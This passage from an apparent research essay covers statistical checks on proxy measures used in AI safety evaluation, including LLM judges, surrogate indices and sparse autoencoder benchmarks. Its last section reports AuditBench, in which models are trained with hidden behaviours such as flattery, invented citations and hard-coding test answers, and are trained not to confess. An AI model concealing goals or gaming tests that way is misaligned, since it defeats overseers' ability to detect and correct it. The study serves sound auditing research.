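Schultzberg also applied the method to real experiments from the news site Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. He removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, then kept one comparison from each of 183 tests. An LLM judge rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating measured how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, without withholding the point to make them click.

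After the noise correction, the R² was 0.023. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because real differences made up 93% of the variation in the judge's scores and 74% of the variation in clicks. At a 10% risk, the release threshold was 134 points. Two ratings can differ by at most 100 points, so every headline would have needed a real experiment.

This is how the rule should behave when a proxy has almost no predictive value. The result is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, though, because the judge rated clarity and the outcome was clicks. An unclear headline may attract more clicks because it holds back the point. A judge prompted to predict clicks might have done better. Schultzberg also sorted the headlines into ten classes by the feature that had changed, but each class had only 9 to 27 comparisons, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within it.

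### Ways the method goes wrong

**A log can contain too few interventions.** In Schultzberg's simulations, where the true R² was 0.6, a fifth of the logs with 100 past changes produced a rule that exceeded its 5% target error rate. The share fell to 13% with 200 changes and 6% with 400. In the worst log, 17% of released changes failed to help. A team can compensate by calculating its threshold for a lower risk than it is willing to accept, but it will then have to run more full experiments.

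**Very noisy outcomes.** Noise in the outcome is a particular problem when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's transcripts are harmful and experts read 500 from each version. The difference in harm rates then has a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points. If the true effects of changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, more than 80% of the variation in the estimates is noise. The correction then subtracts most of the measured variation, so small errors in the noise estimate have a large effect on the result. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.2, and noise variances twice as large as the true variances, the corrected R² was typically off by 0.24, which is more than the true value.

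If experts read the same transcripts that the judge scored, the errors in the two measurements can be correlated. For example, if one version happens to get harder tasks in that sample, both the judge and the experts will mark it down. In Schultzberg's simulations, ignoring an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.98 and the error rate to 11.6%, against a target of 10%. Safety teams should either use separate samples for the two measurements or estimate the correlation from the individual transcripts and subtract it.

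**Pooling unlike classes.** A simple example reproduces Schultzberg's pooled R² of 0.81 from two classes with no relationship inside either. Suppose the true effects on the two measurements vary independently within each class, each with a variance of 1. Both average effects are −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Pooling the classes adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, so R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81. This R² comes entirely from the difference between the classes, and the team already knew which class each change belonged to.

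In a more realistic simulation, the R² was 0.72 for edits to a model's instructions and 0.02 for swaps of the whole model. Pooling the two classes gave an R² of 0.27, which is not accurate for either. A rule based on the pooled data released about 10% of the model swaps on the judge's score alone. The correct threshold for model swaps was 13.5 points, which would have sent essentially all of them to a full experiment.

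The osteoporosis researchers also wanted to know whether their result applied to other kinds of drugs, since most of their trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) included too few trials of other drugs to analyse separately. Removing them changed the R² for spinal fractures only from 0.73 to 0.78, but they made up just two of the 14 trials, so removing them could hardly have changed it much. Both trials fell on the fitted line, which is more reassuring, though two points are too few to establish that other drugs follow that line in general.

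With more data, a team can fit a separate slope for each class and check whether the slopes differ. It can also fit the line on some interventions and predict the outcomes of the rest. Neither check reliably reveals a class that nobody has thought to separate. Schultzberg simulated a log in which one change in five came from a hidden group whose scores were only weakly related to outcomes. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of released changes failed to help, compared with a target of 10%.

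Many teams run a costly experiment only if a change first does well on a cheap test, so their logs cover a narrower range of proxy scores. This shrinks the raw correlation, which makes the proxy look weaker than it is, but correcting for noise can reverse the error and make the proxy look too strong.

Suppose the true effects on both measurements have a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.5 for each, and the true R² is 0.6. In a complete log, the estimated effects on the score have a variance of 1.5. If the log contains only changes with above-average scores, that variance falls to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves 0.05, which is far too low an estimate of the true effects' variance. The formula for R² then gives about 2.4, which is impossible, and software that forces estimates into the permitted range reports an R² of 1.

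A team that knows the old screening rule can correct for it with a statistical model of the missing part of the log. If nobody recorded the rule, the team should start a new log and run the costly experiment on some changes that would have failed the screen. The same problem returns once a team releases changes based on the proxy alone, because the team then stops measuring their outcomes.

### What a team with ten past interventions can conclude

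Ten interventions are too few to validate a proxy for release decisions. Suppose a team measures ten pairs of effects without noise and finds a correlation of 0.8, or an R² of 0.64. The usual 95% confidence interval for R² runs from 0.12 to 0.90. The observed correlation would have to be at least 0.96 to meet the German standard for high reliability.

The release threshold would not be much use either. In the support-agent example, suppose the team fits an ordinary regression to ten past changes and happens to get exactly the right line. The sample is so small that, after allowing for uncertainty, the team could release only changes that raise the score by at least about 9 points. That is almost four standard deviations above the average change, so practically none would qualify.

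Counting how often the proxy gets the direction right is simpler, but ten cases give little evidence here too. If the proxy was right all ten times, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). To bring that limit down to 5%, the team would need 59 correct predictions in a row. The medicines app described earlier gets two edits a week, so 59 cases would take about 30 weeks and 2,000 hours of pharmacists' time.

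Ten interventions can be enough to reject a proxy. A proxy that predicts the wrong direction of effect 5% of the time would be wrong on three or more of the ten only about 1% of the time. The team should count only interventions whose effect on the outcome is clearly positive or negative, since a noisy estimate can have the wrong sign by chance. A single clear reversal is also worth investigating, especially if the proxy improved a lot and the harm was serious.

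The team can also hide the outcome of each intervention in turn, predict it from the other nine and compare the prediction with the actual outcome. Bujkiewicz and colleagues use this check on stomach cancer trials. It will show whether one unusual intervention is responsible for the whole relationship, but ten interventions are too few to prove that the predictions are reliable.

Meanwhile, the proxy can help decide which changes get the costly measurement first. Changes with unusually large effects on the proxy, in either direction, add the most information about the slope. Picking only the changes with the best scores would create another screened log. Other developers may have comparable experiments, and pooling them would help if the interventions belong to the same class. Pooling would be easier if the developers agreed on common measurements and data-sharing terms before running the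 experiments, which the osteoporosis researchers had no chance to do.

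## Combining many cheap measurements with a few costly ones

A team with too few past experiments to rely on its proxy can measure the outcome on a small random sample of the current cases and use the proxy on all of them to make the estimate more precise. The team uses the sample to correct the proxy-based estimate in each experiment, so it does not have to assume that the proxy still works as it did in earlier ones.

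### Correcting a judge with a random sample

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 8% of them as harmful. The true share of harmful transcripts is 8%, minus the share that are false alarms, plus the share that are misses. Humans can estimate these two shares by labeling 200 of the transcripts, drawn at random, and counting the judge's mistakes of each kind.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this idea into a general method. Let f be the judge's verdict on a transcript (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and Y the human label. Then

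estimate = (average of f over all transcripts) + (average of Y − f over the labelled sample)

The first term has expected value E[f] and the second has expected value E[Y] − E[f], so their sum has expected value E[Y], the true rate, however inaccurate the judge is. This holds only if the sample is random and the judge was not trained on the sample's labels. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

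With n labelled transcripts and N judged ones,

standard error = √[(variance of Y − f) / n + (variance of f) / N]

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, the judge flags 16 of the 200 labelled transcripts, and the humans find 3 false alarms and 1 miss. The estimate is 8% + (1 − 3)/200 = 7%. The variance of Y − f is 0.0199 and that of f is 0.0736, so the standard error is √(0.0199/200 + 0.0736/10,000) = 0.0103, or 1.0 percentage point.

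The labels alone also give an estimate of 7%, since 14 of the 200 transcripts are harmful, but with a standard error of 1.8 points. Humans would have to label about 610 transcripts, three times as many, to reduce the standard error to 1.0 point without the judge.

The judge helps because a small sample can contain too many harmful transcripts by chance. If the judge had flagged 20 of the 200 sampled transcripts and made the same four mistakes, humans would have found 18 harmful transcripts, and their labels alone would have given an estimate of 9%. The combined estimate would still be 7%, because it subtracts the difference between the judge's 10% flag rate in the sample and its 8% flag rate across all transcripts.

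### Weighting a less accurate judge

Now suppose the humans find 8 false alarms and 2 misses. The estimate is 8% + (2 − 8)/200 = 5%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts has made the estimate slightly less precise, even though the judge agrees with humans on 95% of transcripts. If the team replaced the judge with a coin toss, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be about 4 points.

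Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = (average of Y in the sample) + λ × (average of f over all transcripts − average of f in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two averages of f have the same expected value. The most precise estimate comes from

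λ = (covariance of Y and f) / [(1 + n/N) × (variance of f)]

For the judge with ten mistakes, λ is 0.48 and the standard error falls to 1.2 points, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 310 would without the judge. For the judge with four mistakes, λ is 0.79 and the 200 labels give about the same precision as 720. For the coin, the true λ is zero.

With this weighting, the method does at least as well as labels alone in large samples. In a sample with only ten harmful transcripts, both λ and the standard error are rough estimates.

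The possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. If the judge has scored a very large number of transcripts, each human label is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) labels would be without the judge. That is 1.3 labels at a correlation of 0.5, about 2 at 0.7 and about 5 at 0.9, so even a very good judge leaves about a fifth of the labelling to be done.

A team can gain more if it knows which kinds of cases the judge gets wrong. A flag might nearly always mean harm in a medical conversation but seldom in fiction. The method of Ji and colleagues uses the labels to estimate what a verdict implies for each kind of case, then applies the same correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, and these rates can also differ between kinds of output.

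### Drawing the sample

The formula corrects the judge's mistakes but not a biased choice of transcripts to label. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a case at Meta, where a team wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue full of suspicious ones. The experts had marked 31.9% as scams. After reweighting to resemble the whole platform, the figure was 3.0%. (Meta altered the published numbers somewhat for confidentiality.)

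Prediction-powered inference would not have fixed the team's estimate. With one of the three candidate proxies, it lowered the estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the reweighted estimate of 3.0%. Even the reweighted estimate is uncertain, because a few accounts carried much of the weight. If the true rate is near 3%, a random sample of 200 accounts would have estimated it with a standard error of about 1.2 points, without any proxy.

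A team can label more of the suspicious cases if it sets the sampling rates itself and corrects for them. With the more accurate judge above, humans could label 60 random flagged transcripts and 140 random unflagged ones. Weighting each group's harm rate by its share of all transcripts (8% flagged, 92% unflagged) would estimate the overall harm rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, using the same 200 labels.

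To estimate a treatment effect, the team needs a random sample from each arm, because the correction can differ between arms. In the earlier coding-agent example, the control arm's correction is −3.2 points (6.8% harmful against 10% flagged). Applying it to the new version's 4% flag rate would give a harm rate of 0.8%, but the experts found 8.7%.

The difference between the two arms also combines the errors of both estimates. With 200 labels per arm and the more accurate judge, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the team could not reliably detect a change of one or two points.

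A team may also want to train the judge on its human labels. The judge will then make unusually few mistakes on those transcripts, and the correction will be too small. Setting some labels aside for training avoids this but leaves fewer for the correction. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both purposes. They train several versions of the judge and check each one on labels it has not seen. This gives more precise results than setting labels aside.

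The Meta tool that Darmon and colleagues describe first checks the labelled sample. It then compares proxy and outcome in single cases, in overall estimates and across settings, and suggests a correction for each kind of failure. It does not always recommend correction, because correcting an unbiased proxy only adds noise. Correction raises the standard error of the more accurate judge's average verdict from 0.3 points to 1.0.

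The 200 labels are too few to show that this judge has no bias. It overstates harm by an estimated 1 point, with a 95% interval from understating harm by 1 point to overstating it by 3. A team would need much more evidence to justify skipping the correction.

### Predicting a long-term outcome

If the outcome is years away, nobody can label even a small sample of current cases. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs an experiment that recorded the short-term measurements and a separate dataset that recorded those measurements and the eventual outcome.

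From the separate dataset, they estimate the average outcome for people with given short-term measurements and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index. They calculate it for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the arms is the estimated long-term effect. In a simple linear model without background characteristics,

long-term effect = sum over the measurements of (coefficient in the separate data × effect in the experiment)

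Suppose that in a chatbot's old logs, each additional percentage point of wrong answers in the first week predicts a 0.3-point increase in the share of users who leave within a year, and each additional point of refusals predicts a 0.5-point increase. An update reduces wrong answers by 2 points and raises refusals by 1. The predicted change in departures is −2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.1 points, a slight improvement. If the coefficient for refusals were 0.7, the predicted change would be +0.1 points, and the update would look harmful.

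Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that was already known to have raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They built the index from data on employment, earnings and welfare receipt in three other Californian counties. With the first six quarters of data, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. The average employment effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstates the nine-year effect because the effect faded later.

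The result is encouraging because the other counties had emphasised training, while Riverside pushed people to take any job. But the index gave only 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. The researchers knew that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

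The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Treatment in the experiment is random, or random once the researchers adjust for background characteristics.
- **Surrogacy.** The short-term measurements and background together meet Prentice's main criterion.
- **Comparability.** The same short-term measurements and background predict the same average outcome in both datasets.

Without outcomes from the experiment, we cannot tell from the data whether surrogacy and comparability hold. Measuring more things in the short term makes surrogacy more plausible, because the treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome without affecting any of the measurements. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who has learned from informative advertisements that clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring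 the time people spend on the seller's website would reveal part of the problem.

Adding more measurements does not necessarily solve the problem of common causes. People with a lot of free time use an app more this week and are also more likely to use it next year. An index built from old logs will attribute some of that later use to this week's activity. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this misattribution can occur even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measurements, and that it can produce a surrogate paradox. Randomising the treatment does not help, because it does not randomise how active people are. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes an index for cases with unobserved common causes, but any such index needs its own assumptions.

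Athey and colleagues also calculate how wrong the index can be. If comparability holds and treatment changes the outcome by at most c among people with the same measurements and background, the estimate is off by at most c. A safety team could use this to calculate how large a hidden harm would have to be to reverse its decision. If nothing limits c and the outcome has no upper or lower bound, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

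*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, on these methods in practice. The experts thought effects rarely change sign over time, but knew of exceptions. In one, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

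The experts also warned that the index often has much narrower confidence intervals than the real outcome, because its intervals leave out the risk that the assumptions are wrong. People can also exploit the index. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises activity on day 7 without the usual effect on day 60. Where possible, the experts preferred to learn the relationship from past experiments, though few companies have run enough long experiments to do this.

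### AI predictions as surrogates

Medical researchers have begun to use an AI model's prediction as the surrogate. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) consider a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers train the model on untreated patients, then give it one ECG from before a treatment and one from after. They use the change in predicted risk to estimate the treatment's effect.

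A very accurate model can still get this wrong, because the treatment may affect the heart in a way that an ECG does not show or that never occurred among the untreated patients. Dean and colleagues therefore distinguish predicting a distant outcome from automating a measurement that doctors already make. A model that reads tissue samples as a pathologist would can replace the pathologist's reading, but not necessarily the measurement of patients' survival. Similarly, an LLM judge that applies an expert's rubric can replace the expert's scoring, but not necessarily the measurement of the outcome that the scores are meant to predict.

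When they cannot justify the assumptions, Dean and colleagues collect a few true outcomes and correct the predictions with prediction-powered inference.

A trial may need a single score that investigators fix in advance. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, argue that the surrogate index is unsuitable for this because it includes patients' characteristics before treatment, which investigators could exploit when choosing whom to enrol. They instead use only measurements taken after treatment, and choose a score so that the treatment's effect on it matches the effect on the outcome in many kinds of patients. Matching only one average effect would be weak evidence, because almost any measurement that the treatment changes can be rescaled to match it. Their score predicted effects better than established methods in simulations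 and in data from one real experiment, but it too fails if the treatment can affect the outcome without changing the measurements.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the team can get trusted labels for a random sample of the current cases before it has to decide.

A team that can collect some costly measurements should usually combine them with the proxy. In the medicines app, pharmacists read 1,000 replies for each edit. If the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.7 with theirs, and the judge read many more live replies, the pharmacists could get about the same precision by reading about 500. At a correlation of 0.3, the judge would save them only about 9% of the work, and relying on the pharmacists alone would be simpler.

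If the labels would come too late, the team can use the proxy in place of the outcome, but only if it has good trial-level evidence for that class of intervention and can reverse its decision. Darmon and colleagues describe a financial team at Meta that had to wait more than 60 days to learn who had failed to pay. A model's immediate predictions were poor for individual cases, but across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the trial-level R² was 0.82, and the predictions had the right direction in 23 of the 27. The Meta team now uses the predictions to decide whether to go ahead with a change, and waits for the real outcome when it needs to know the size of the effect.

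*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes from experiments at Netflix that the benefit of running more and shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. That tradeoff is reasonable for a company that can undo a bad change next month, but it is a poor argument for removing a safeguard against a catastrophe.

If the team has neither timely labels nor trial-level evidence, it should use the proxy only to choose what to test first. A team that replaces the outcome with the proxy still needs audit experiments, which measure the outcome on a random sample of later decisions.

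### Rare harms and outcomes nobody can label

Labelling a random sample helps little when harms are very rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing none. Suppose the judge flags one transcript in 10,000 and the humans find no mistakes in their sample. The formula then gives a misleadingly small standard error of 0.01 percentage points. Finding no misses in 200 transcripts is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, which is 150 times the rate at which the judge flags anything. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, humans would have to label about 30,000 transcripts without finding a miss.

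Labelling more of the flagged transcripts reveals false alarms but not misses. If the judge gives a graded score, humans can concentrate on the unflagged transcripts with the most suspicious scores. They will find more harm per label this way, but will rarely read a harmful transcript that the judge scored as least suspicious.

More labels do not correct the errors of labellers who cannot recognise the outcome. If experts read transcripts for signs of a hidden goal, prediction-powered inference estimates how often they would report such a goal. With 20,000 labels the confidence interval will be very narrow, but it will not account for the possibility that the experts are wrong.

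## Interpretability proxies under test

Nobody has a known-correct account of what a large language model is computing, so interpretability researchers judge their tools by proxies. Since 2025, several groups have tested these proxies, mostly on sparse autoencoders, a tool the field has put a lot of work into.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network stores concepts in overlapping combinations of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activation as a much longer list, often with 16,000 or 65,000 entries, nearly all zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will correspond to one concept, such as cake or the French language. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activation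 from the few nonzero latents.

In the basic version, an activation x gives the latents h and the rebuilt activation x̂:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vh + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many latents. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them.

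Researchers use the latents to understand a model, by seeing which ones are active on a given text, or to steer it, by strengthening one of them. Strengthening a "cake" latent should make the model talk about cake. Finding out how well an autoencoder serves either purpose takes a lot of work, so most comparisons use cheaper scores:

- **Sparsity** is the number of latents active on each token, typically 20 to 200.
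- **Reconstruction** measures how well the model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Suppose its prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 if the activation is set to zero, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt activation. The autoencoder then recovers (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss.
- **Automatic explanation scores** use a language model. It reads texts that activate a latent, writes a description of the latent, and then predicts from the description which new texts will activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions.
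- **Probing** picks the few latents most related to a known concept, such as a person's profession, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone.

Sparsity and reconstruction are easy to measure, and training already optimises them, but an autoencoder could score perfectly on both and still be useless for explaining the activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide autoencoder could rebuild every activation exactly with only one latent active at a time, by acting as a lookup table with a separate entry for each activation.

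A milder version of this problem, called feature absorption, occurs in practice. Every pig is a mammal, so separate latents for "pig" and "mammal" would both be active on the word "pig". The autoencoder can use one fewer active latent on that word by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. This improves the sparsity score, but a researcher who relies on the apparent "mammal" latent will miss mentions of pigs.

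### What SAEBench found about the older proxies

Karvonen and colleagues built a suite of eight measures and applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Besides reconstruction, automatic explanation and probing, the suite measures feature absorption and how well an autoencoder helps to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. The other three measures test whether the autoencoder keeps different concepts apart:

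- **RAVEL** changes latents to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, and checks that the model still associates Paris with the French language.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents most relevant to one category, such as one profession, and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.

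The older proxies did not reliably predict the results on the newer ones. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was somewhat worse than the leading designs at reconstruction for a given sparsity. But at the sparsity levels researchers usually use, it did best on five of the eight measures, including feature absorption and RAVEL.

Increasing the number of latents in the autoencoders from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and automatic explanation scores, but for most designs it also made feature absorption worse and lowered the SCR score. A team that relied on reconstruction would have chosen the larger autoencoders without noticing these drawbacks.

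This looks like a surrogate paradox, but the "outcomes" here are also proxies. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore show that the scores disagree, but not which ones to trust. They also found that Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared in a much smaller language model, perhaps because the tested concepts were less developed in that model.

### An audit of the newer proxies

Chanin (2026), a co-author of the suite, later tested whether its measures were good enough to replace the old ones in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores had to be noise. He then calculated how large a difference between two autoencoders' scores, with one run each, is unlikely to be due to chance.

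In a separate experiment, he trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, with three training runs for each. He checked whether each measure could tell the variants apart despite the randomness of training. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Separates similar variants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | Yes |
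| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Yes |
| Automatic explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 | No |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | No |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 | No |

For TPP, in the last row, one autoencoder would have to score almost twice as high as another before the difference exceeded the noise. Automatic explanation has little noise of this kind, but it still could not separate the variants, because their scores varied as much between training runs as between settings.

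Chanin compared 34 measures, counting different settings of the same test separately, and only seven could separate the variants with confidence. Four of these were the old reconstruction measures, two were versions of probing on 113 datasets, and one was the combined RAVEL score. For nine measures, the three training runs gave three different winners among the four variants. Chance alone would produce that result three times in eight, so a team that trains each variant once and publishes the winner may be reporting a chance result.

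The reconstruction measures distinguish similar autoencoders more precisely than any other measure in the suite, but they do not show which autoencoder a researcher would find more useful.

To test validity, Chanin needed autoencoders whose quality he could calculate, so he trained 35 of them on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Each autoencoder had room for about a quarter of the features. He then compared the scores with how closely each autoencoder's latents matched the true features.

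Probing did fairly well. For concepts that the autoencoders had room to represent at least partly, its rank correlation with true quality ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But its scores reached a ceiling early. In one version of the test, almost every autoencoder scored above 99%, although their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP had almost no correlation with this measure of quality at its standard setting (−0.03), and a negative correlation (−0.69) with a second measure of whether the latents are active at the right times. SCR's correlation was 0.65 when it deleted ten latents and −0.64 when it deleted 500. Even with ten deleted, an artificial autoencoder built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders.

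Scores on both measures also fell as autoencoders trained on a real language model. TPP fell in every autoencoder with 50 or more latents deleted, and SCR fell in two of four at its standard setting. Longer training may really damage an autoencoder in some way, for instance by increasing absorption, but both measures also fail on artificial data, where the result does not depend on that question. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

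This weakens some of the evidence for the Matryoshka design, because SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which it did best. Its results on absorption, RAVEL and probing are unaffected.

Checking whether a score is repeatable and whether it separates variants shows whether a proxy can detect a treatment effect at all. These checks don't test surrogacy, because they involve no outcome. The test on artificial data compares systems, with each autoencoder as one case, so it belongs with individual-level evidence. However, it comes closer to trial-level evidence than a comparison of patients would, because most of the difference between two autoencoders is the effect of design changes the researcher chose, while patients differ in many ways that no doctor chose.

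That argument applies only to changes as large as those in the test. The measures ranked very different autoencoders on the real language model in broadly similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of the four similar variants were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Most new proposals are small changes to an existing design, which is where the proxies are weakest. Automatic explanation and RAVEL have not had this validity test, because the artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language.

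### Does an interpretable autoencoder steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared a proxy, the automatic explanation score, with a steering score, which is closer to a practical outcome. They trained 90 autoencoders, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure steering, they strengthened latents while the model answered ordinary requests. An LLM judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the latent's concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them gave a score of zero.

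The Kendall rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For normally distributed scores, the correlation would correspond to an R² of about 0.2, well below the German agency's rejection threshold of 0.49. Noise in the two scores may have hidden part of the relationship, since each autoencoder's steering score came from 100 latents and only a few instructions.

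This too is a cross-system comparison, and part of it is between autoencoders for different language models, which a researcher who wants to steer one particular model would not be choosing between. Within a single language model, the correlation averaged 0.33, which is the closest these data come to a trial-level result for changes in design and sparsity.

The relationship seemed to depend on sparsity. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token, fell to 0.18 at 160 active latents, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Each group had only 15 autoencoders and still mixed three language models, so the pattern needs checking. If it holds, the explanation score is a reasonable guide for very sparse autoencoders but not useful for dense ones.

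Wang and colleagues suspected that most latents are bad for steering, however easy they are to describe. They therefore chose latents by a different proxy, which measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes when a latent is strengthened. This takes one extra run of the model. In the three language models, choosing latents this way more than doubled the average steering score, from 0.133 to 0.328, from 0.171 to 0.399 and from 0.142 to 0.289. All three new scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

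The abstract then reports that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes once the best latents have been selected, but the calculation behind this correlates interpretability with the *percentage gain* from selecting latents. That correlation is −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. So more interpretable autoencoders do not benefit more from better selection, but they could still steer better after selection if they steered better before. Testing this would require correlating interpretability with the final steering scores.

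The medical cases help explain why the new selection method succeeded. An explanation score comes from observing when a latent is active, whereas the new proxy comes from changing the latent and measuring the effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. Neither proxy shows whether a person would understand the latent, so researchers who want both understanding and control will need to measure each.

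### Tools that work alone but do not help an investigator

A good latent is useful to an auditor only if it leads to the right conclusion about what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* tests this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either good replies alone or good replies along with confessions as examples of what to avoid. Adding the confessions made the models more secretive.

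An AI agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model checked whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration, which makes 896 investigations per tool.

Three of the tools got around the model's training as a chat assistant. One made the model continue raw text, one made it write the user's next message, and one wrote the first few words of its reply for it. Each had a basic version and an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. A fourth tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program.

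| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| User's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| First words of reply, assisted | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the same three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that work on a model's internal activity did worse than the assisted ones. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the more secretive models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, nine of the 12 tools gave worse results than using no extra tool, and the best raised the success rate by only 2.1 points.

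The researchers had also tested the tools without the agent, by applying each one to a model and asking an LLM judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it.

The agent often did not use a good tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the investigations where it had the basic raw-text tool, it never tried it. When it could write the first words of a reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The assisted versions support this explanation, since they use the same three techniques and succeed far more often.

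Some tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated. After reading summaries of the Petri transcripts, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as with no extra tool. In half of those investigations, it tested ideas taken from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

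The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoder latents about the input and output formats of programming competitions were a strong hint, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

Autoencoders did sometimes help. For one group of models that argued against regulating AI, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with either of two assisted tools, so a team with those tools would have gained little from the autoencoder.

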